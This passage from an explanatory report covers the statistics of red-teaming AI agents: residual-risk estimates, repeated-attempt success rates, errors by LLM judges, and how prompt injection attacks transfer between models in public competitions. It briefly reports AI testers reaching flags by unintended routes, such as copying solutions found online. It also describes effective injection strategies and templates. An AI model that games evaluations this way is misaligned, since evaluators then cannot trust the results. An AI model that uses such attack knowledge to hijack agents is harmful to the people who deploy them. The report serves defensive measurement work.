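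One reason is that this kind of fuzzer learns from its results. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer makes more inputs like it, so its later inputs are not random draws from the same pool. Ten minutes into a run, Böhme's method predicted that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of the program's statements five minutes later, but it covered 83.3%. Human red teams learn from their results too, and one successful attack often gives them ideas for several others.

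The statistics also apply only to what the tester can reach. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) points out that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach. If a red team has no account that can use the assistant's calendar tool, a flat discovery curve is no evidence about that tool.

An owner mostly wants to know the residual risk, which in this research means the chance that the next test reveals a bug nobody has found. If the software has shown no bugs so far, this chance can't be higher than the chance that the next test reveals any new behavior, since a new bug is one kind of new behavior. The Good-Turing figure can therefore serve as a cautious estimate of the risk.

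The estimate can be much too cautious when discoveries come in clusters. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in which the hundredth run of a program enters a rarely visited region with about a thousand pieces of code. Each piece counts as seen once, so the estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one piece of code seen only once. Three of the 100 runs do, so their estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, their method's median error was about a fifth of the original method's.

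Flaws can also cluster in red team reports. A team that discovers a hidden administration page may report eight flaws behind it that no other team reports. The 1.6 new flaws expected from an eleventh team could therefore reflect a small chance of finding many, and most new teams might find none.

Learning can cause an error in the opposite direction. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites earlier research showing that existing methods significantly underestimated the remaining risk for fuzzers that learn from feedback. A Good-Turing estimate from an adaptive red team may therefore be too low.

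A simple rule is to stop testing when the rate of discovery falls below a set minimum. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, gives the example of stopping when a fuzzer finds fewer than ten new branches of code in 15 minutes. But someone who checks an estimate after every test and stops the first time it looks low enough will tend to stop when chance has made the estimate too low.

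*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for AI agents with an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure that stays valid however often the tester checks it. The method works like a gambler betting against new kinds of failure. To test whether the chance of one is below 1%, the gambler might gain 1% after every test without a new kind and lose nearly everything after a test with one. If the chance is really 1% or more, the gambler can't expect to make money, so a twentyfold gain is strong evidence that the chance is below 1%. With these stakes, that gain takes about 300 tests in a row without a new kind of failure. The full method combines many stakes and starting points, so that early failures don't ruin the calculation.

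This guarantee applies to tasks that resemble the agent's actual use. Li and colleagues extend it to tests drawn from a different but known mix of tasks, but an attacker picks the tasks most likely to cause failure, and nobody knows that mix in advance. The bound is therefore more useful for estimating accidental failures than failures caused by attacks.

### How quickly discoveries dry up in practice

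Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how many machines it takes to find flaws in almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer found the same known flaws in half the time. But finding each additional flaw within a fixed time took exponentially more machines, for example twice as many for each new flaw. This suggests that an attacker with a similar method and resources can easily rediscover what a test found, but would need far more resources to find the flaws it missed.

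That pattern holds for one method, and a new method can restart the curve. Engineers had been fuzzing the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for years before AI tools arrived. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports a steep rise in the kernel's catalogued vulnerabilities. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026, one scan by an unreleased OpenAI model found 948 different kernel flaws that gave an attacker full control, at a cost of about $1,280 per flaw.

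Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that about a third of the flaws OpenAI found were already under public discussion. If we treat the public and the model as independent testers, the public had found about a third of all kernel flaws of this kind. The real share could be lower, because many of the public reports probably came from similar AI tools.

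Rediscovery has become common enough to change the Linux kernel's rules for handling flaws. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, reports that flaws found with AI now go through a public process without a period of secrecy, because AI tools find the same bugs so quickly that secrecy only delays the fix.

Bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, are an imperfect way to measure rediscovery, even though many people attack the same target. They usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, so people have little reason to report one they think is already known. A falling number of reports may also mean that participants have moved to a better-paying program. A company that wants to use its bounty data for these estimates should at least keep duplicate reports and record how many people were looking.

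### Counting flaws in a language model

All of these methods require a rule for deciding when two findings are the same flaw. For a language model, the choice of rule can matter more than the data. Suppose a red team records 100 successful attacks on the email assistant, each with different wording. If each wording counts as a separate flaw, there are 100 flaws seen once and none seen twice. The bias-corrected formula then gives about 100 × 99 / 2, or 4,950 undiscovered flaws. With 200 such attacks, it would give almost 20,000. But if each mechanism counts as one flaw, and the 100 attacks use six mechanisms that each appear many times, the formula gives zero undiscovered flaws.

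The same problem affects discovery curves. In a 2026 indirect prompt injection competition, the number of successful attacks grew almost linearly, which could happen even if the attacks exploited only a few weaknesses.

Li and colleagues describe three ways to decide whether a failure is new. A tester can use a preset list of categories, ask whether existing fixes would have prevented the failure, or measure how similar it is to earlier failures. With a preset list, the fake legal request and the fake calendar invitation from the earlier example might both belong under "obeys instructions in incoming material". Under the second method, the invitation is a new failure if the company's fix was a filter for fake legal requests, but not if the fix was to block all messages to outside addresses.

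The rule based on fixes is probably the most useful for an owner, because the count then shows how much work remains. But the count also depends on the quality of the fixes, so a company that blocks individual phrases will keep finding "new" flaws.

Testers can also group a model's answers by meaning. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives an example in which 21 meanings remain unseen, each with a 1% chance of appearing in any response. Five more responses would reveal only about one of them. An owner planning another day of testing needs to know how many new weaknesses that day is likely to reveal, which can be far fewer than the number that remain.

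Grouping the flaws in the bank data changes the estimate of what the teams missed. Meyers and colleagues sorted the 37 flaws into seven broad categories, such as improper access control. Only one category was reported by a single team, and none by exactly two. Chao2 therefore estimates that the teams missed no categories, although, based on the same reports, they missed an estimated 13 or more individual flaws. Both estimates can be right, but an owner can't repair improper access control without knowing where it occurs.

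Broad categories are at least easier to apply consistently. Two of the researchers sorted the flaws independently, then measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement was 0.39 for specific types of weakness and 0.67 for the broadest categories.

It is still unclear whether a deployed language model has few enough weaknesses to count. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues that a small number of recurring patterns covers most failures, and proposes that the number of known patterns grows only logarithmically with the number of failures observed. If so, going from 100 to 1,000 observed failures would add about as many patterns as going from 10 to 100. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested this with a discovery curve from a single deployment. A company could draw one from its red team records by going through the successful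 attacks in order and keeping a running count of those that needed a new fix.

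## Repeating attacks on one AI agent

A planted email that fails against the email assistant on Monday may work on Tuesday, even if neither has changed. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the planted email gets the assistant to forward a message 5% of the time, a single attempt will usually fail.

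Lowering the temperature makes the most likely text even more likely, which reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025) notes that a model's output can vary even with settings that should make it deterministic. It also cites research in which changing only the format of the background information, for example from plain text to Markdown, changed an older model's results by up to 40%. The assistant's input changes in small ways all the time as new messages arrive in its mailbox.

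An agent's results vary more because it works in several steps. When an attack is repeated, the assistant might search the mailbox for slightly different words and never open the planted email. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026), a report on tests of a new model, therefore counts only the attacks that the model viewed. This is a sensible way to measure a model's resistance, but a deployment's owner needs to know how often the whole attack works. If the assistant opens the email half the time and obeys it in 10% of those cases, the attack's success rate is 10% against the model and 5% against the deployment.

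### Automated testers vary too

Many automated testers are AI agents, so they also behave differently from run to run. Suppose one breaks into the assistant in 30% of its runs. It may write a reliable attack in 30% of runs and a useless one in the rest, or it may always write an attack that works 30% of the time. The company can find out which by saving each attack and sending it to the assistant 20 more times. In the first case, some attacks will work nearly every time, so anyone who obtains one can reliably break in. In the second, each attack will work about six times in 20.

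In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four language models each attack an ordinary server 100 times, with the same instructions and a limit of 25 steps per run. The server had three services, each with a known flaw, and should have responded in much the same way every time, so almost all the variation between runs should have come from the tester.

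| Model used as the tester | Runs that exploited no service | One service | Two services | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 0 | 7 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 6 | 2 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 6 | 38 | 56 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 21 | 18 | 36 | 25 |

The table is not a fair ranking of the models. Overloaded servers at Anthropic cut short 39 of Claude's runs. Claude exploited all three services in all 58 runs without such a failure, so it may well have been the most reliable of the four. Erdem also left Claude's temperature at 1.0 by mistake, while the others ran at 0.3. The three cloud models received only the latest part of their conversation at each step, but qwen, which ran locally, kept all of it. Claude and qwen attacked one virtual machine, and the other two models attacked a second one with the same configuration.

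The variation within each of the other three models is more convincing, because each model's conditions stayed nearly the same across its 100 runs. In 52 runs, qwen reported the job finished before exploiting every service. GPT-4o-mini ran out of steps in 23 runs, and its 100 runs followed 98 different sequences of attack stages.

These models were small or old by late 2026, so their success rates are a poor guide to current ones. But stronger models' results can also vary a lot from run to run on harder targets. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten websites modeled on real security failures. The models solved nine of the ten, but on three of those they succeeded in only 30% to 60% of runs. One of the three sites had an unprotected folder. The agents wrote their own lists of likely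 folder names, and when a list didn't include the right name, they missed the folder and tried more sophisticated attacks.

Happe and Cito likewise observe that the same AI tester finds different vulnerabilities in the same test network from run to run. In one of their examples, the researcher Sean Heelan had OpenAI's o3 examine part of the Linux kernel's code 100 times, and it found a flaw in only eight.

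Combining several runs makes up for much of this variation. In Erdem's data, qwen exploited all three services in only 25% of runs, but it exploited the individual services in 44%, 42% and 79% of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of finding each of these flaws within five runs is at least 93%.

Happe and Cito object that repeated runs take more time and resources, and could give away a secret test. Wiz Research and Irregular put the cost at around $2 per run and think that four or five runs are unlikely to set off an alarm. Cost is therefore a weak reason to stop after one run against a small target.

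Repeating an attack doesn't help when every run misses the same thing. No run solved the tenth challenge, which required looking for leaked login details in public code repositories. Wiz Research and Irregular also describe a real investigation in which people gave an agent three web directories as a starting point, and it searched them for an hour without finding anything. A person who searched more widely found the way in after about five minutes. More runs from the same starting point would probably have failed too, so it makes sense to vary the instructions or the model between runs.

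Studies of AI testers typically used one to ten runs per model, according to a survey that Erdem cites. Erdem recommends at least 30. Even with 30 runs, a measured success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, compared with about 10 points for 100 runs.

### The chance of at least one success

An attacker usually needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

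1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 5% chance per attempt, ten attempts give 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, and 100 attempts give more than 99%.

The formula uses the success probability for a particular scenario, and substituting an average over several scenarios can give a very wrong answer. Suppose a red team tests two agents in the same ten scenarios. Attacks on the first agent succeed 5% of the time in every scenario. Attacks on the second succeed 50% of the time in one scenario and never in the other nine. The average attack success rate is 5% for both agents.

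| Measure | Agent with 5% everywhere | Agent with one weak scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per attempt | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that one attempt works in the weakest scenario | 5% | 50% |
| Chance of breaking the weakest scenario in ten attempts | 40% | 99.9% |
| Expected number of scenarios broken, with ten attempts at each | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Which agent is safer depends on the attacker. Someone with a single attempt who knows about the weak scenario is ten times as likely to succeed against the second agent. Someone whose goal requires one of the other nine scenarios will never succeed against the second agent, but will eventually succeed against the first. The second agent is probably easier to fix.

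One attempt per scenario can't distinguish these agents, because few or no attacks would succeed against either. With ten attempts per scenario, about five attacks in total would succeed against each agent. Those successes would be spread over several scenarios for the first agent but would all be in one scenario for the second.

Real agents seem to lie somewhere between the two, with large differences between scenarios. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes attempts to make agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks, from sending an innocuous email to stealing and deleting a user's files. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed, so in some cases the attack must have had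 little or no chance.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in a much newer model, Mythos 5. It tested the model as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, using attacks from professional red teamers and ten attempts per scenario. Without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 71 scenarios. If all the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, that number would have been about 125. With the safeguards in use at the time, 6.5% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 25 scenarios, compared with about 63 if all had been equally vulnerable.

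By these figures, in scenarios where at least one attack succeeded, roughly half of attempts worked without safeguards and a third worked with them. An attacker who had already found a weak scenario would therefore have needed only two or three attempts on average. Anthropic then updated the safeguards, and no attack succeeded against Mythos 5 with the new ones in place. How much that result proves depends on how many attempts and scenarios were tested.

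More attempts keep revealing weaknesses, but at a falling rate. VentureBeat's article on Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 reports that a single attempt on an agent operating a graphical interface, without safeguards for the agent, had a success rate of 17.8%. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%. If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach that rate.

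The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which often isn't true. In Erdem's study, Claude exploited the database flaw in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50, because the service failures became more common. A temporary condition like this can affect all ten attempts made on one afternoon. An attacker may also learn from each failure, and a company that notices the attempts may block them.

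The right number of attempts depends on the deployment. Anyone can send the email assistant hundreds of messages, but an employee who uploads a dozen manipulated receipts to the expense agent will probably attract attention. A company might therefore care most about the success rate after 100 attempts for the assistant and after two or three for the expense agent.

### What a success rate counts

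The success rate per attempt can differ greatly from the success rate per scenario. In Anthropic's test of Mythos 5, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts and 55% of scenarios (71 of 129). The rate can also be counted per model, and it was 100% in the large competition that CAISI helped to analyze, because attackers hijacked every model at least once.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many published "attack success rates" are the share of goals the attacker achieved, often with several attempts at each. They show the effect of repeated attempts in an experiment with two Llama 2 models, using 100 harmful requests and 49 settings for the random choice of words. The success rate for a single response stayed around 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature.

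The reason is the same as in the ten-scenario example. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but gave a small chance of success to others that had almost none. The average hardly changed, but repeated tries turned those small chances into successes.

Repetition can also make a sophisticated attack look better than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% with about as many tries. The two studies judged success differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, anyone presenting a new attack should show that it beats repeating the plain request.

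Averages also hide differences in severity. CAISI's 57% average counts sending an innocuous email the same as stealing files, so CAISI recommends looking at the rate for each task too. A low success rate for stealing files may matter more than a high one for sending a harmless message.

### Errors in judging success

With thousands of attempts, people can't read every result, so testers often use another language model as a judge. If a is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average:

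measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Suppose a judge recognizes 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes. If half of all attacks succeed, the measured rate is 47.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. If only 2% succeed, the measured rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. An agent with a true rate of 1% would score about 5.9%, so the judge would make a twofold difference between the two agents look small. False alarms matter most for agents that resist nearly every attack, because the judge has so many failed attacks to misclassify.

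If people have checked enough of the judge's decisions to estimate t and f, they can correct the measured rate by calculating (measured rate − f) / (t − f). For the first agent, this gives (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 2%. When the true rate is this low, the result is sensitive to small errors in f. Changing f from 5% to 6% would bring it below 1%.

Repeating an attack makes a false alarm more likely. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes will report at least one success in 63% of scenarios after 100 attempts at each, even if the attack never works.

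*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that this happens in practice. The researchers ran five attack methods on four openly available models and collected responses that an automated judge classed as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of them and found only 1,437 harmful. One of the attack methods tries up to 10,000 times per request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses.

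That result exaggerates how bad the judges are in ordinary use, because the selection left out everything the first judge had classed as safe, including most of the obvious refusals. But the remaining responses are the ones that inflate a success rate. The researchers suggest multiplying the measured rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirm. They also found that evaluations became more reliable when they collected several flagged responses for each request instead of one.

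Those models were chatbots, and an agent's actions can be easier to check. Anthropic used a program in each browser scenario to verify whether the attack succeeded. For the email assistant, the company could check whether the outgoing mail contained the confidential message.

Language models can also judge agents well if they have good evidence. In *SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, the judge based its decisions on evidence of what the agent had done. It agreed with people who hadn't seen its decisions on 96 of 100 attempts, and all four errors were false alarms. Four false alarms per 100 attempts would still outnumber the real successes against an agent if only 2% of attacks on it succeeded.

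*SynChain*'s result may not hold for other judges. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether language models could recognize when an agent had wrongly claimed to have finished an ordinary task. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best judge scored about 0.64 on one set of tasks. The judges tended to treat a long series of actions as evidence of completion, even if none of the actions had changed anything. A judge that does this might count an attack on the email assistant as successful because the assistant searched for and opened the confidential message, even though it never sent the message.

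Automatic checks can also be wrong. Many security tests hide a secret code, called a flag, and count a run as successful if the agent submits it. In tests by CAISI, GPT-5 solved three challenges with the help of solutions it found online. Wiz Research and Irregular found that a mistake in their setup had let an agent take a flag from a database outside the challenge. In both cases the flag was correct, but the agent hadn't broken into the target as the testers intended.

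Failures need checking too. In an earlier draft, Erdem reported that Claude had refused to attack in 42% of runs. Erdem withdrew the claim after reading the full logs and finding that every one of these "refusals" was an error message from Anthropic's overloaded servers. The software had recorded refusals and server errors under the same label.

### When two success rates can be compared

Suppose the company's red team reports a 40% success rate against the email assistant in March and 5% in June. The drop could mean that the assistant became much safer, or only that the team measured success differently. An unchanged assistant could produce both figures if the March figure is the share of scenarios broken within ten attempts and the June figure is the share of single attempts that worked.

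A fair comparison should use the same scenarios, unit of counting, number of attempts and standard for success. The judge's errors should also be similar, which using the same judge doesn't guarantee. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful response, but rarely made that mistake with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method. The company could have people check 100 of the judge's decisions from March and 100 from June, including some it classed as failures.

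The attacks should also be equally well suited to both targets, which is harder to arrange. CAISI found that the strongest existing attack hijacked its Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent 11% of the time, while the best attack red teamers developed for that model worked 81% of the time. If a team spends two weeks adapting its attacks to one agent and then sends the same texts to another, the second agent may look safer only because the attacks weren't adapted to it. Giving the team equal time to adapt its attacks to each agent is fairer, although the team may still learn from the first and do better against the second.

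A large number of attempts can also make a comparison look more precise than it is. Suppose an assistant is vulnerable in one in ten of the scenarios it faces, and attacks succeed half the time in those and never in the others. The true average success rate is 5%. A random selection of ten scenarios will include no vulnerable ones about 35% of the time, and the measured rate will then be zero even after thousands of attempts. It will include two or more about 26% of the time, and the measured rate will then be around 10% or higher. The margin of error therefore depends mainly on the number of scenarios. Testing both versions of the assistant in the same scenarios removes some of this chance variation from the comparison.

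These problems often can't be corrected afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the records of earlier ones lacked the necessary detail. If the company records the scenario, attack, settings, outcome and judge's decision for every attempt, it can later recalculate the March figure the same way as the June figure.

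## When an attack on one model works on another

Suppose the company wants to switch the email assistant to a different model and change nothing else. Its red team has a list of planted emails that worked on the old model, and the company wants to know how many will work on the new one. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a target other than the one it was developed against.

To measure transfer, researchers take attacks that succeeded on one model (the source) and send the same texts to other models (the targets) in the same scenarios. They repeat this for several sources and arrange the success rates in a matrix, with a row for each source and a column for each target. Each row shows how well attacks that broke one model work on the others, and each column shows how vulnerable one model is to attacks that broke the others. The diagonal, where source and target are the same, shows the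 share of attacks that work a second time on the model they already broke.

### Transfer among models from 2025

The attacks in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) came from a month-long public competition. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents running on 22 models to break their rules. In one of the 44 scenarios, participants had to trick a medical clerk agent into revealing another patient's records. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every scenario.

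The researchers then picked up to five successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 4,700 in total, and reran them on 19 models. Their published matrix covers 14 models, five of which appear here:

| Source of the attacks | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33% | 23% | 31% | 42% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 42% | 36% | 41% | 51% |
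| GPT-4o | 19% | 20% | 58% | 46% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9% | 10% | 21% | 56% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 8% | 12% | 25% | 50% |

Llama 3.3 70B was vulnerable to attacks from every source (last column), but attacks found on it rarely worked on the stronger models (last row). Attacks found on o3 worked better on Llama 3.3 70B than on o3.

Across all 14 models, attacks succeeded an average of 30% of the time on models other than their source. They succeeded only 48% of the time when rerun on their source, so much of the apparent failure to transfer is due to the attacks being unreliable.

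In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) gave the transfer rate as 15% to 50%, depending on the model, and concluded that a prompt injection that works in the wild "probably affects your agent deployment as well". That is too strong for a single attack on a robust model, because the attack would not work about 85% of the time. It's more reasonable for a large collection of attacks. When Zou and colleagues tried one attack per scenario, the models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly all of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

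### A second competition with stronger models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the later competition that CAISI helped to analyze. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and didn't reveal this in its final answer. A program usually checked the action, and a language model judged the answer.

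Participants succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 scenarios of the main contest, and Opus 4.5 in only 13.

The researchers selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, which gave them 2,679, and reran each one once on every model that could handle the scenario. The combined attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model that anyone can download. The results depended heavily on the source:

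| Source of the attacks | Attacks rerun | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44% to 81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% on Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

The researchers also published 95 attacks on Qwen that worked on no closed model. According to Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, the team released these attacks because their failure on closed models made them safe to publish. The number therefore doesn't measure how often attacks transfer. If the 95 came from the 276 Qwen attacks in the table, up to two-thirds of the 276 may have worked on at least one closed model.

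### Why attacks on a robust model transfer better

A robust model filters out weak attacks. Suppose a red team writes 900 weak planted emails and 100 strong ones. The weak emails fool a vulnerable model 10% of the time and never fool a robust one. The strong emails fool the vulnerable model 50% of the time and the robust one 10% of the time.

The team will have about 140 successes on the vulnerable model, 50 of them with strong emails. If it sends those 140 emails to the robust model, about five will work, or 3.6%. Only 1% of all 1,000 emails would work on the robust model, so the list from the vulnerable one still has some value. The team will have only ten successes on the robust model, but all ten emails will be strong, so about half of them will work on the vulnerable model.

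The asymmetry isn't much evidence for Dziemian and colleagues' suggestion that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The suggestion may be true, but the example with 1,000 emails produces the same pattern without any assumption about why some emails are stronger.

Easier scenarios may also explain part of the 44% to 81%. Attacks on Opus 4.5 could only come from scenarios in which someone had broken it, and these were probably easier for attackers whichever model ran the agent. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro came from all the scenarios, including the hardest.

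This can't explain the earlier competition's results, because every model there had failed in every scenario. The researchers could select up to five attacks for each of 22 models in each of 44 scenarios, or 4,840 in total, and they found 4,700. Each source therefore contributed nearly the same mix of scenarios, yet the asymmetry remained. Attacks from o3 succeeded 37% of the time on average, those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning 39%, and those from Llama 3.3 70B 16%, all measured on the 11 models other than these three.

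To use this pattern, the company has to know which of its two models is more robust, and general ability doesn't predict that well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across the 13 models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was weak and could easily have been due to chance.

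### Biases in the transfer figures

Selecting only successful attacks raises the transfer rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 45% of the selected attacks, compared with 8.5% of all attempts in the competition. The higher figure is relevant if an attacker already has a list of working attacks, but it is little help in predicting whether the next email from someone who is still experimenting will succeed.

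Participants could also take an attack that worked on one model and adapt it for others. This probably raises the transfer rate too, especially for attacks on robust models. If someone writes a planted email for Qwen, improves it on GPT-5 and finally breaks Opus 4.5 with it, the email counts as an Opus attack, but it is likely to work on the other two models because it was partly developed on them. This kind of reuse may have happened in Zou and colleagues' competition. They added o3 late and warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it, presumably because participants arrived with attacks they had already tested.

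In the 2026 competition, the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of activity. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across nine models and 21 scenarios. Someone who keeps reusing such a template will raise the measured transfer rate, while someone who specializes in one model will lower it, so the net effect on the rate is uncertain. The figures are certainly less precise than the number of attacks suggests. For the 44 attacks on Opus 4.5, a success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points even if 44 people had written them independently.

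Each attack was also counted against the model it was first found on, which makes a model's average too high if it is much more vulnerable to those attacks than to others. This matters most for Opus 4.5, where at least half of the 44 attacks first found on it worked again, accounting for at least 22 of its roughly 67 failures. Leaving those attacks out would lower its rate from 2.5% to 1.7% or less. The same change would lower Qwen's rate from 53% to 48% at most. The 44% to 81% range isn't affected, since it covers only the other models.

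Testing each attack once per target gives an unbiased estimate of the average success rate, but it understates how many attacks would eventually work for someone who can retry them.

The contest conditions also favored attackers. They could see the whole conversation before the point where their text would appear, and they knew which action they had to cause. The organizers asked companies to turn off the filters that some normally run alongside their models. In a real deployment, the same attack might fail because it refers to the wrong message or because a filter blocks it.

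### Successes grew in step with attempts

In the 2026 competition, the number of successful attacks on each model grew almost linearly with the number of attempts. Participants needed about 200 attempts per success against Opus 4.5 and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they did not seem to be exhausting either model's weaknesses. A red team that seeks highly transferable attacks by testing a robust model should therefore expect to make many more attempts.

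The straight lines don't imply an unlimited number of flaws, because the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so a reworded attack counted as a new success. The organizers also introduced scenarios in waves, so people had new targets before they had exhausted the old ones. Nobody repaired the models during the contest, so an attack that worked in the first week could keep working.

Some of the lines became steeper for a while, and for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 the sharpest rises coincided with the discovery of templates that worked across many scenarios and models. One participant's discovery can therefore raise the success rate against several models at once, which is a problem for anyone relying on different models to fail at different times.

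### Do models fail together?

Suppose the company uses a second model to check every message before the email assistant sends it, so an attack has to fool both. If each model fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, an attack gets past both 0.25% of the time. If half the attacks that fool the first model also fool the second, the rate is 2.5%, ten times as high. Zou and colleagues warn of such "correlated failures" across AI systems.

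In both competitions, attacks that broke one model were much more likely than an average attempt to break another. This is good evidence that models' failures are correlated, but it provides less evidence about the cause. Some attacks are better written than others, and a good attack will tend to work on many models even if the models were developed separately.

Sharing a base model had the clearest effect with OpenAI's o3-mini, which Zou and colleagues tested at two levels of reasoning effort. Attacks found on each version succeeded on the other 58% or 59% of the time, about as often as on the version where they were found. Switching on reasoning made more difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Attacks found with reasoning on worked about equally well with it off (37% and 36%), but the success rate of attacks found with reasoning off fell from 42% to 23% when it was on.

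There is much less evidence that different models from the same company share weaknesses. Zou and colleagues say that they do, and give Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 as examples. But in their matrix, attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 24% of the time, and attacks on OpenAI's o3 succeeded on it 23% of the time. Attacks on GPT-4.5 succeeded on GPT-4o 35% of the time, slightly less often than attacks on three Claude models did. Attacks on Llama 3.3 70B, another Meta model, succeeded on Llama 3.1 405B less often than attacks on any other model did. In these pairs, any effect of coming from the same company is small compared with the differences in attack strength.

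Shared training data and methods may explain why attacks transfer, but this is still conjecture. AI companies train their models on overlapping web text and teach them to follow instructions in similar ways, which could give them similar weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues suspect instruction training because one template worked on nine models from several companies, and CAISI describes shared weaknesses in following instructions as only a potential cause. But each model also receives instructions and data through a single channel, which could make them all vulnerable to the same attacks even if their training had nothing in common. Neither competition could separate these explanations, because that would require comparing models that differ in only one respect, such as the data used to teach them to follow instructions.

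Models also have weaknesses of their own. Text imitating a model's private reasoning was among the most effective strategies against the Claude, GPT and open models, but the open models were also vulnerable to strategies that ranked much lower overall. A second model from another company may therefore stop some attacks that the first would miss, but the deployer should measure how often both fail on the same attack instead of multiplying their separate failure rates.

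### When a way of searching transfers

A red team can reuse both the texts of its attacks and what it has learned about which kinds of request and which tactics are worth trying. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether an automated tester could transfer this second kind of knowledge between two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B.

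Their system combines harmful requests with tactics from a large collection and has a language model turn each combination into an attack. A small neural network learns from the results which combinations are likely to work. The researchers trained it for 10,000 attempts on one model and then used it for 5,000 attempts on the other, without further learning. These are the results for the version that concentrated most on what had worked before:

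| Target | Random combinations | Learned on the target itself | Learned on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
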